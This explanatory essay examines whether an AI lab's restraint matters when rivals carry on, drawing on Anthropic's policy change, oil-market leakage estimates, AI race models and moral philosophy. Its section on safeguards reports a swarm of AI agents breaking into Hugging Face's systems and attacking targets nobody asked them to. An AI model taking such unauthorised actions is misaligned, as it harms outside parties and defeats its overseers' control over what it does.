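# Competitive replacement: does one AI lab's restraint achieve anything if rivals carry on?

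## The claim that a lab which holds back is simply replaced

The *frontier* consists of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these companies are *mission-bound labs*, meaning that their legal form or governing documents commit them to a purpose besides profit, usually some version of making sure that AI benefits humanity.

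Such a lab may hold back by training its next model later than it could, keeping a finished model from the public, or turning a customer away. This is *structural restraint* when the limit comes from the lab's own legal form, governing bodies or published policies rather than outside law. A common objection to relying on such restraint is that rivals will supply whatever the lab declines to build, release or sell, which is called *competitive replacement*. If the objection holds, charters and boards mainly determine which company leads the field and have little effect on how dangerous the field becomes.

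### The structures that restrain a lab

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and since a restructuring in October 2025 it has run its business through a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit appointing the corporation's directors.

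Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect directors to its board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board consults the trustees before changing the policy, and the trustees can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

That policy is a *safety framework*, a published document in which a developer ties levels of model capability to safeguards. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own.

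People disagree about whether any of these structures binds a company when money is at stake. The replacement argument is that even if a structure works and the lab does hold back, its restraint does little good.

### Who makes the argument

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) summarises an early version of this claim by the blogger Scott Alexander. According to this argument, people who worry about AI and press for a slowdown will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones will get to powerful AI first. Alexander applied the same reasoning to countries, with the United States as the careful party.

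In February 2026 Anthropic, a mission-bound lab, used this argument to explain a change in its own rules. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if it could not guarantee proper safeguards. Version 3 of its policy replaced that promise with measures that include some commitments whose force depends on what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, quoted the remarks and granted them "a kernel of truth", but called them a spurious justification, arguing that Anthropic's inability to control its competitors is no reason to stop leading by example.

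In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on many developers and no single one can bring it down. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others trained and deployed models without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. This is a forecast, and Anthropic cites no case in which a lab paused and the predicted harm followed.

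Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no one company could slow development without regulation. In September 2026 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. The article relied mainly on Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but in the words it quoted he wrote only that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. This is a reason to slow down, but he does not say there what rivals would do if OpenAI did. In the same week the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the replacement argument to countries, saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

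Most of these speakers have a stake in the answer. Kaplan, for example, was defending his employer's decision to drop a burdensome promise. The statements are decent evidence of what people at the frontier believe about their rivals, but only weak evidence of what those rivals would do.

### Four premises and three strengths

The argument becomes easier to test as a set of separate claims about the rivals of a lab that holds back:

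1. They are *able* to do what the lab declines to do.
2. They are *willing* to do it.
3. They are *less careful* than the lab in how they do it.
4. The lab's restraint *does not change their conduct*, apart from the gap it leaves for them to fill.

The claim rests on several assumptions, and each can fail on its own. A rival may lack the chips to train a comparable model, or may have the model but fear the scandal of selling it for a particular use. It may be about as careful as the lab it replaces. It may also copy the restraint under pressure from its own staff or from a government that has noticed the first lab's example.

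People draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The weakest is that restraint achieves less than it seems to, because rivals do part of what the lab gave up. A stronger one, and the plain reading of Kaplan's remark, is that restraint achieves nothing. The strongest, stated in the policy, is that under some conditions a lab that stops makes the world less safe.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Say a lab gives up an amount *A* of some activity, and rivals make up a fraction *r* of it. This fraction is the *replaced share*, and it runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Let each unit of the activity carry a danger *h* when the careful lab does it and *k* when rivals do. The total danger then changes by

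*A* × (*r* × *k* − *h*).

If this is negative, restraint helped. If rivals are equally careful (*k* = *h*), restraint helps whenever the replaced share is below 1, and it never does harm. If rivals are twice as dangerous per unit, restraint helps as long as they fill less than half of the gap, and hurts beyond that. The strongest conclusion therefore doesn't need full replacement, but it depends heavily on the third premise. The claim that restraint achieves nothing is the hardest of the three to sustain, because it requires *r* × *k* to equal *h*, which happens if equally careful rivals replace everything, or by coincidence.

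The formula leaves out the policy's further claim that a lab which falls behind loses its capacity for safety research, a loss that would add to the harm of stopping. It also leaves out any change in how rivals behave, which the fourth premise assumes won't happen.

Some replacement is nearly certain in a competitive industry, and it is easy to go from there to total replacement without noticing. Much of the argument's everyday persuasiveness comes from this step. Grace suspects that people thinking about AI risk often treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. She allows that this diagnosis may be unfair. Even if it is, restraint can still do a good deal of good when replacement is only partial.

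### Four things a lab can restrain

The replaced share also depends on what the lab is holding back.

The first possibility is that a lab slows its training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, based on the company's own account, that in November 2026 Anthropic moved early training of its next model back by about six weeks. When one lab slows down, rivals that already train as fast as their chips and staff allow can't easily speed up. But they may overtake it, and then the date when someone first reaches a given capability depends on them. A leading lab that slows down alone can therefore delay that date by at most its *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of the next lab able to build an equally capable model.

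A lab can also finish a model and not release it. The public then has no comparable model until a rival has built one, so the delay can again last only as long as the lab's lead over its rivals.

Replacement is probably quickest when a lab turns down a customer or a use, at least where the customer does not need the very best model. If a lab refuses a contract for surveillance work, for example, a rival that already sells a good enough product and is willing to sign can take the contract without developing anything new.

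Safeguards, the last of the four, come in two kinds, and the replacement argument applies directly only to the first. These safeguards stop outsiders from misusing a model, such as the filters Anthropic runs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A determined user who meets such a filter can try another company's model, so the protection is only as good as the least guarded model that can do the job. The second kind keeps a lab's own systems from causing harm. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. A lab that prevents such an accident on its own machines does not make one more likely at a rival, unless the precautions slow the lab down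 and let a rival with less secure machines take the lead.

Kaplan was speaking about training. Even if he was right, a lab could still achieve something by refusing a customer or securing its own agents.

### Grace's objection to the race framing

The second premise, that rivals are willing, usually rests on the idea that AI development is an arms race in which stopping is too risky for anyone. Grace objects that people who argue this way assume there is an arms race when they should prove it. She uses three simple games to show that whether labs or countries are in an arms race depends on the payoffs.

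In each game two players choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In the *arms race*, a player who builds while the other holds off takes everything the other has, which is ten units. In the *suicide race*, if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units. The third game, the *safety-or-suicide race*, has a 50% chance of that ruin if anyone builds, and otherwise plays out like the arms race. One player's expected payoffs follow from these rules:

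| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds, the other holds off | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| This player holds off, the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the first game building is better whatever the other player does, and in the second holding off is always better. In the third the best move is to match the other player, building if they build (−6 beats −10) and holding off if they hold off (0 beats −1). With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the game is an arms race up to a 45% chance of ruin, a suicide race from 90%, and the matching game in between. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and she concludes only that it is "very non-obvious that we are in or near an arms race".

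Writing in TIME the following year, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would. She also pointed out that a company has different stakes from everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved.

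This last point can also support the replacement claim, because players act on their own estimate of the danger and their own share of the prize. A rival that puts the chance of ruin at 5% is playing the arms race and will build, whatever the careful lab believes. Grace lists many valuable technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning, as evidence that economic pressure is weaker than people think. But laws or widely shared norms account for much of the restraint in those cases, so they are weak evidence about what happens when one firm abstains and its competitors face no such pressure. The games also don't apply well to an ordinary refused contract, which carries no risk of shared catastrophe. Her objection does establish that whether rivals are willing to replace a lab that holds back is a question of fact about those particular rivals.

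She challenges the fourth premise with a more detailed model, in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities and each benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work. In one of her examples, unaligned AI carries a 7% chance of doom and one developer puts everything into capabilities. If the other puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to its opponent. Putting everything into safety is still its best choice, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely.

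The result depends on the opponent using the research, as Grace's imagined critic points out. It also depends on a lab that has dropped back still being able to do useful safety work, and Anthropic denies this in its policy. Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives the denial some support when he says that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of that period's weak models would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. If useful safety work needs current models, a lab that falls far enough behind has less research to pass on, though a delay of some weeks is unlikely to put it that far behind.

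The fourth premise faces another objection. Anthropic's stated strategy is a *race to the top*, in which rivals copy its safer practices under pressure from recruits, customers and the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this works best from the lead, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race there as well. If he is right, rivals respond to what a leading lab does, and a leading lab that slowed down should reduce the pressure on them. But a rival might instead see the leader's pause as its best chance to overtake, and speed up.

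## How much of one lab's restraint rivals make up

Critics raise the same objection when a government stops drilling for oil on its own land or an investor buys a well to close it. They say someone else will pump the oil. Economists call the part of the lost production that others make up *leakage*, and they estimate it from how buyers and sellers respond to prices. Their method also works for other markets, and it doesn't rely on what a company believes about its rivals.

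### A firm withdraws from a market

Suppose a careful firm slightly reduces its sales of a product. At the old price, buyers now want more than firms offer, so the price rises. Rivals then sell more and buyers buy less, until supply matches demand again. The replaced share is the fraction of the firm's reduction that rivals make up.

Its size depends on two numbers. The rivals' *supply elasticity*, e_s, is the percentage by which they expand when the price rises by 1%. The size of the *demand elasticity*, e_d, is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If the price rises by *x* percent, rivals add e_s × *x* percent of the market's volume and buyers give up e_d × *x* percent. Together these must equal the quantity withdrawn, so *x* cancels out and

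replaced share = e_s / (e_s + e_d).

Suppose e_s is 2, e_d is 0.5, and the firm withdraws 1% of the market's volume. The price rises by 0.4%, rivals add 0.8%, and buyers go without the other 0.2%. Rivals therefore replace 80% of the volume the firm withdrew.

The formula treats the firm as a tiny part of the market. If the firm supplied 40% of the market, only the suppliers of the other 60% could respond, and with the same elasticities the replaced share would be about 71%. This correction matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies make most of the sales.

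In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) apply the formula to crude oil. They averaged nine published estimates of the supply elasticity (0.42) and 21 of the demand elasticity (0.33 in absolute value), which gives a replaced share of 56%. They reject the claim, made by some supporters of American drilling, that other producers replace every barrel. That would be true only if buyers ignored the price altogether or sellers would supply any amount at the same price. The 56% figure is inferred from a model, because nobody can observe which well elsewhere pumps more when one in New Mexico closes.

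How the formula applies to AI depends a good deal on whether rivals have spare chips. A rival with a finished model and idle chips can take on another customer at little extra cost, so its supply is very elastic and the replaced share is close to 1. If every lab's chips are fully used, a rival can serve the new customer only by giving someone else less, and the total falls by more. Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities because drillers and drivers can't adjust much within a few months. In AI too, the replaced share in the first six months after a lab withdraws could be quite different from the share five years later, when rivals have built data centres and customers have found other ways to do the job.

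Rivals also replace less of what a lab withdraws if the withdrawal reduces demand. *Partners Not Rivals*, a Resources article on American energy policy, explains that when supply and demand fall by the same amount, the price doesn't move and leakage disappears. A lab would get some of this effect if its refusal to sell a product convinced customers that they shouldn't want it.

### When withdrawing does harm

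The earlier formula for total danger implies that withdrawal increases the total if rivals are more than 1/*r* times as dangerous per unit as the careful firm, where *r* is the share of the firm's withdrawn output that rivals replace. If they replace 80%, the threshold is 1.25 times. If they replace 56%, as in the oil market, it is about 1.8 times.

Oil passes this test comfortably. Over its whole life, a barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes emissions equivalent to about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with about 520 for the average barrel. Closing an oil-sands well saves the 650 kilograms per barrel, but replacement production adds back a little over half of the 520. Prest and colleagues put the net saving at 350 kilograms per barrel. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations, which covered many combinations of closed and replacement wells.

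The result depends heavily on barrels of oil being similar. On average, three-quarters of the emissions come from using the oil, and that part varies little from field to field. AI products may differ far more. If a rival's model had no filter against questions about weapons, a determined attacker's use of it might be ten times as dangerous as their use of the withdrawn model. Withdrawal would then do more harm than good if the replaced share were above 10%. The replaced share may also be higher for the most worrying customers, since someone bent on misuse will try harder to find another supplier.

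### The date of a capability

Price elasticities are little help with a model that nobody has built yet. Restraint can then change when someone first reaches a given capability.

A leader that slows down alone can put this date off by no more than its lead. If the lead is *g* months and the leader delays its arrival by *D* months, the date moves back by the smaller of the two, min(*D*, *g*). With a lead of 3 months, a delay of 1.5 months moves the date back by the full 1.5 months. A delay of 6 months moves it back by only 3, and the rival takes the lead. If a lab that isn't leading delays, the date doesn't change.

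*Who Can Say No?* (2026) claims that a company that pauses alone may give up its leading position and years of progress without making anyone safer. As far as dates go, this is right for a lab that is behind, but for a leader it holds only for the part of the delay that exceeds its lead. Anthropic said it had put off early training in November 2026 by six weeks. That delay would count in full if the company led by at least six weeks, which would have to be checked against measured leads between labs.

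This arithmetic leaves out the leader's effect on the rival. Rivals learn from the leader's published research, from staff who change employers, and from seeing what its models can do, so a leader that slows down gives them less to learn from. If each month of the leader's delay delays the rival by *s* months, the rival arrives *g* + *sD* months after the leader's original date, and the frontier is delayed by min(*D*, *g* + *sD*). With the same 3-month lead (*g*) and 6-month delay (*D*), the frontier is delayed by 4.5 months instead of 3 if *s* is 0.25, and by the full 6 if *s* is 0.5.

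The spillover can also be negative. If the rival sees the pause as an opportunity and speeds up by a quarter of a month for each month of delay, the 6-month delay sets the frontier back by only 1.5 months. The values of *g*, *D* and *s* used here are all illustrative.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in more detail. Each month, the follower closes part of the gap by picking up what the leader knows. In this model, a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses, which corresponds to a spillover of one half in the simple formula. But the model was fitted to both figures, so they illustrate a spillover of one half and are not evidence that this is the true value.

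Rivals may also slow down because they feel less pressure. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months when all three labs race, and would take 69 under a common limit on computing power for research. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not as much, and risk falls much less than under the common limit. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is structured, and that they may not reinforce the first lab's restraint. Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario and set the strength of the competition to match it.

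*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a lab's computing power keeps growing while it pauses, so it passes through later levels of capability faster than it otherwise would. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts the share of computing power it spends on research from 50% to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, only about four months later. *D* therefore has to be the delay in arrival, which can be much shorter than the pause.

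### Whether one reckless lab is enough

The market arithmetic fits well for harms that add up across companies, such as fraud. If several labs sell models that help with fraud, there is more fraud than if only one does. A lab that stops selling reduces fraud by the amount its model contributed, minus the amount rivals make up.

A catastrophe is different, because a single lab may be enough to cause it. Suppose three labs each have an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is about 14%, and it falls to just under 10% if one lab stops. If one of the three is instead reckless, with a 50% chance, the total is about 55%, and it falls by little more than two percentage points when a careful lab stops. Even if rivals replace none of its work, the careful lab gives up as much as before for about half the benefit.

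In the extreme case, safety depends only on the most reckless lab's conduct, so another lab's restraint helps only if it changes what the reckless lab does. Whether restraint can do this depends on how the labs' incentives interact.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Grace's arms race is a *prisoner's dilemma* because each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. One lab's restraint gives the other no reason to hold back, so the restrained lab loses.

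Her safety-or-suicide race, with its 50% chance of ruin, is an *assurance game*, in which each player does best by doing what the other does. It is stable for both to hold off or for both to race, and one player's restraint can change a rival's choice if the rival believes in it. With her invented payoffs, a player does better by holding off only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will too. A vague statement of good intentions may therefore achieve nothing, even when every lab would prefer a joint slowdown.

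RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the choice of whether to speed up development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), weighing the advantage of being first against dangers such as losing control of the system. It concluded that incentives are likely to keep favouring acceleration, a situation that resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but warned that its model doesn't capture the race's full complexity.

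Players in both games can only build or hold off. Race models let players choose how careful to be, and three of them give rather different results for how much one player's care achieves.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

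A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *t*, its chance of winning rises by *t*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *t*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero once *μ* is at least *e* × *n*.

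Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Lower enmity always helps. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, for instance, the 60% in the table drops to 20%.

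A team that takes more care than the rest becomes more likely to lose, and a losing team's care has no effect, which is the replacement argument in a very pure form. But when everyone's capability is known, the leading team can choose a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e* and still win, because a rival that took less care to overtake it would be accepting more risk than victory is worth. A leader with a large enough lead can be perfectly safe.

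The model has one race with one winner. All the teams have the same enmity and care equally about disaster, so none of them represents a mission-bound lab. Teams can't win customers by being safe or copy a rival's precautions, and no law sets a minimum level of safety.

### Two states and a laggard that gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better.

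A state that deploys can choose how powerful a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. Choosing a more powerful version improves its chance of winning, but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well as itself. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so both states have a reason to wait. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and *e* if its rival wins the race, where *e* is the enmity between them and is always less than 1.

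In this model, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on what the state that is behind does. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's cruder technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up and starts to deploy. If enmity is high and the cruder technology is good enough, the laggard deploys it straight away despite the risk. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

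In this model, when a leader pauses and the laggard draws level, the result is good if the laggard was about to gamble. It is bad, as in the replacement argument, if the laggard had been staying out of the race. A leader also has its own reason to hurry when the laggard is gambling, because winning quickly ends the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Better safety technology can also increase the danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever the chance that it causes a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% both do. An advance that brought the risk from just above 17% to just below it would lead the laggard to deploy, putting both states in more danger. This complicates Grace's example of a developer who helps by passing safety work to its opponent, because the opponent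 may then take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

Stafford and colleagues also find a middle range of incentives in which the states refrain from riskier deployment if and only if each expects the other to do the same, which is an assurance game. Their results largely hold when they add more racers or make the harm fall on only one side. But they built the model for states and weapons, and it fits companies less well because companies can sell their products alongside each other. The model also assumes that knowledge grows at a fixed rate for both players, so it leaves out the learning from the leader that would give a leader's delay a larger effect.

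### The most reckless player sets the level

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models *N* players who each decide how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the loosest player's choice determines the risk for all. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and *α* measures how much a small advantage in power improves a player's chance of winning it. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the prize is worth *π*, which can differ between players.

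A player who is stricter than the loosest one can relax a little and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. So, leaving aside players who choose at random, all players are equally loose in equilibrium. How loose they can be depends only on the player who values the prize most, because that player is the first to depart from the shared level.

If the probability of catastrophe rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, then in the safest equilibrium it equals

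1 / (1 + *N*² × (1 + *π*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1) × *α* × *π*)),

as long as this is below the risk of having no restrictions at all. Let the prize be worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. With two players and *α* = 3, the probability is about 7%. With *α* = 30, where a slight edge nearly decides the contest, it is about 42%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage.

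In this setting, a lab that tightens its own restrictions and changes nothing else achieves nothing, as Kaplan's remark implies. It lowers its chance of winning and leaves the risk unchanged. But this follows from Polborn's assumption that only the loosest player matters and the assumption that every player can loosen its restrictions without penalty. The setting assumes the first premise of the replacement argument, that rivals are able to do what the restrained lab won't. No lab has a lead, chips are not scarce, and no rival needs another year to build a comparable model.

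The model also leaves room for one lab's restraint to influence the others. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player gains by being the only careful one. But there are often safer equilibria, in which each player stays careful as long as the others do. Polborn notes that if the players moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain. A lab that committed first, and visibly, could therefore help the field settle on a safer level, but not one so safe that the most eager rival would prefer to break away.

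### Adding or losing a competitor

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams always increase the danger when teams know either no team's capability or every team's. But in Polborn's model, adding players beyond two never makes the safest equilibrium more dangerous and can make it safer, as long as no player values the prize more than it fears a catastrophe. If players value the prize a tenth as much as they fear a catastrophe and *α* = 30, going from two players to five lowers the probability of catastrophe from 42% to 32%.

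The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a player risks by cutting corners. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's recklessness does damage only if that team wins. With five teams, it wins a fifth of the time, so its recklessness is less likely to do damage, but the gain from a slightly higher score is just as large. In Polborn's model, a player who pushes past the threshold destroys everyone, including itself, however many players there are. Adding players instead reduces the gain from a slight advantage, because that advantage is less likely to win the prize.

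*Racing to the Precipice* includes an exception in which extra teams can make the race safer. This can happen when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak enough to gamble. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 6, the probability of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

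This matters when a lab leaves the race altogether. If no team knows anyone's capability, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the probability of disaster falls from 33% to zero when one of three teams drops out. In Polborn's model, with *α* = 30, the same departure raises the probability from about 39% to 42%. Several labs now sell frontier models side by side, which resembles Polborn's contest more than a race with a single winner. But the labs in Gan's model also compete for a commercial prize, and adding labs makes each one race harder, partly because each counts only its own share of the damage its speed may do. The number of competitors is a poor guide to the effect of restraint unless it is clear who bears the risk.

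### Imitation, law and repeated play

In all three models, a rival changes its level of care only because its chances in the race have changed. The models leave out the main ways one lab's restraint could spread: customers may come to expect a safeguard the lab introduced, or a legislature may make it compulsory. They therefore can't be used to show that restraint won't spread.

They also leave out most of the effects of repeated play. Armstrong and colleagues study a single contest, as does Polborn. The GovAI model runs over many periods, but the states respond only to current levels of knowledge, so neither can reward or punish the other for earlier actions. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch one another closely. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that expects to meet the same rivals again may hold back now so that they will hold back later. Conditional promises are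 an attempt to use this incentive.

Some researchers have begun to test how players behave in repeated races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race between two companies in which unsafe development earns more than safe development in every round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Each unsafe choice raises the risk of a setback at the end, which only the winner faces. A company that stays safe throughout therefore gives up an advantage in each round, but is more likely to keep the prize if it wins.

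*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behave in such a race. The experimenters paired participants, had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and varied the size of the private risk. As the title indicates, players turned to unsafe development when they were falling behind. That fits the laggard in the GovAI model, and it suggests that a leader who slows down may take some pressure off the rival just behind it. But the leader may also be tempted to drop its own precautions once it loses the lead. Volunteers in a laboratory game have far less at stake than a company with investors and a payroll, so this is at most a hint about how a real lab would respond.

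## Whether "someone else will do it" is a good reason

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is partly a forecast, which elasticities and race models can help test. But people usually say it as an excuse, reasoning that since the harm will happen anyway, they may as well be the ones to cause it. Philosophers have argued about this inference since the 1970s, and more recently judges have ruled on a version of it in cases about coal and oil.

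### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, described George, a chemist with a new doctorate who can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support them, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older man tells him that the job and the laboratory will still exist if he refuses, and that another candidate, who has no scruples, would do the work with more zeal.

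The story meets every condition of the replacement argument, since the replaced share is 1 and the replacement is more dangerous than George. If only consequences matter, he should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly.

Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that the theory makes George responsible for what other people do, including the zealous candidate's research if George could have prevented it. He also objected that George would lose his integrity by following it, because he would have to give up a commitment central to his life whenever other people's plans meant that doing so had better consequences.

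A utilitarian might avoid the verdict by appealing to remote effects. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* lists two kinds, the psychological effects of the choice and the precedent it sets. This may justify George's refusal, but only by adding consequences that the story left out.

Integrity is hard to apply to a company, except through the people who work there and the purpose in its charter. A lab also rarely knows as much as George, who has been told who will replace him and how that person will behave. A lab deciding whether to sell a model usually has to guess both.

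### Small differences and shared harms

Jonathan Glover, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), treated the replacement argument as one of several related arguments that play down what a single person does. He thought it was very hard to challenge for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, though most people don't take it seriously when they consider actual cases.

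A related argument is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes the contribution only looks small. Rescuing ten people seems trivial when a disaster threatens a million, but it is worth as much to those ten as it would be in a smaller disaster. In other cases the effect on each victim really is too small to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the bowls are empty. Under Glover's *principle of divisibility*, each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm.

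Some harms happen only once enough people have contributed, as when a candidate wins an election. Dividing the harm among contributors makes less sense in these cases, and each contribution should be judged by its chance of deciding the outcome. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a thousand deaths saves one life on average.

These replies deal with differences that are small or uncertain, but they don't quite answer the replacement argument. Suppose a spare bandit is waiting to replace any who drops out. The villagers then lose their lunch whether or not a particular bandit stays at home, and knowing his share of the harm doesn't help him work out what his absence would achieve.

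He has still stolen a hundred beans, and the villagers could reasonably blame him. Whether an act makes a difference is a separate question from whether a person is responsible for it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) describes a related objection, that Glover assumes an act matters only through its effect on others. Someone who cares about fairness can reply that unfair conduct is bad even when it burdens no one.

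Glover did find some consequences that the replacement argument tends to leave out. He wrote that acts of moral independence help to create a climate with less social pressure, which makes it easier for the next person to refuse. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) also explains that if the argument became popular, people could use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover discusses the odd remedy of letting only a few specialists know when the argument is sound.

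### Replaceability in choosing a career

In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), William MacAskill argued that people who want to do good through their work may do more by earning a high salary and giving much of it away than by working for a charity, even if the high-paying career is morally controversial. Part of the reason is that if they turn down a job in finance, someone else will take it, do similar harm and probably donate less. If they turn down a job at a charity, the charity will hire another applicant who does nearly as much good. MacAskill thinks that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that it often matters most in career choice.

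His argument applies to good as well as harm, which people who use it as an excuse tend to forget. If a lab discounts the harm from a dangerous model because rivals would have built it anyway, it should apply the same discount to the benefits it claims for building that model first.

The discount is hard to work out. Benjamin Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) criticised the simple method of comparing a person with whoever would have had the job instead. Whoever misses out on the job does something else, perhaps taking a job from a third person, who then displaces a fourth. The effect of a choice is the sum of the changes along this chain. Similarly, a rival that takes on a customer whom a careful lab refused may have to drop another customer, who then looks elsewhere.

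80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, later became more cautious about replaceability. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that nobody should be confident that replaceability makes a job low-impact without a much more detailed analysis, like the one the organisation had done for doctors. It suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the applicant, and says that people who suit a job very well are probably not especially replaceable. By the same reasoning, the lab with the best model should be the hardest to replace, at least until a rival catches up.

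### Paying people to let a mouse die

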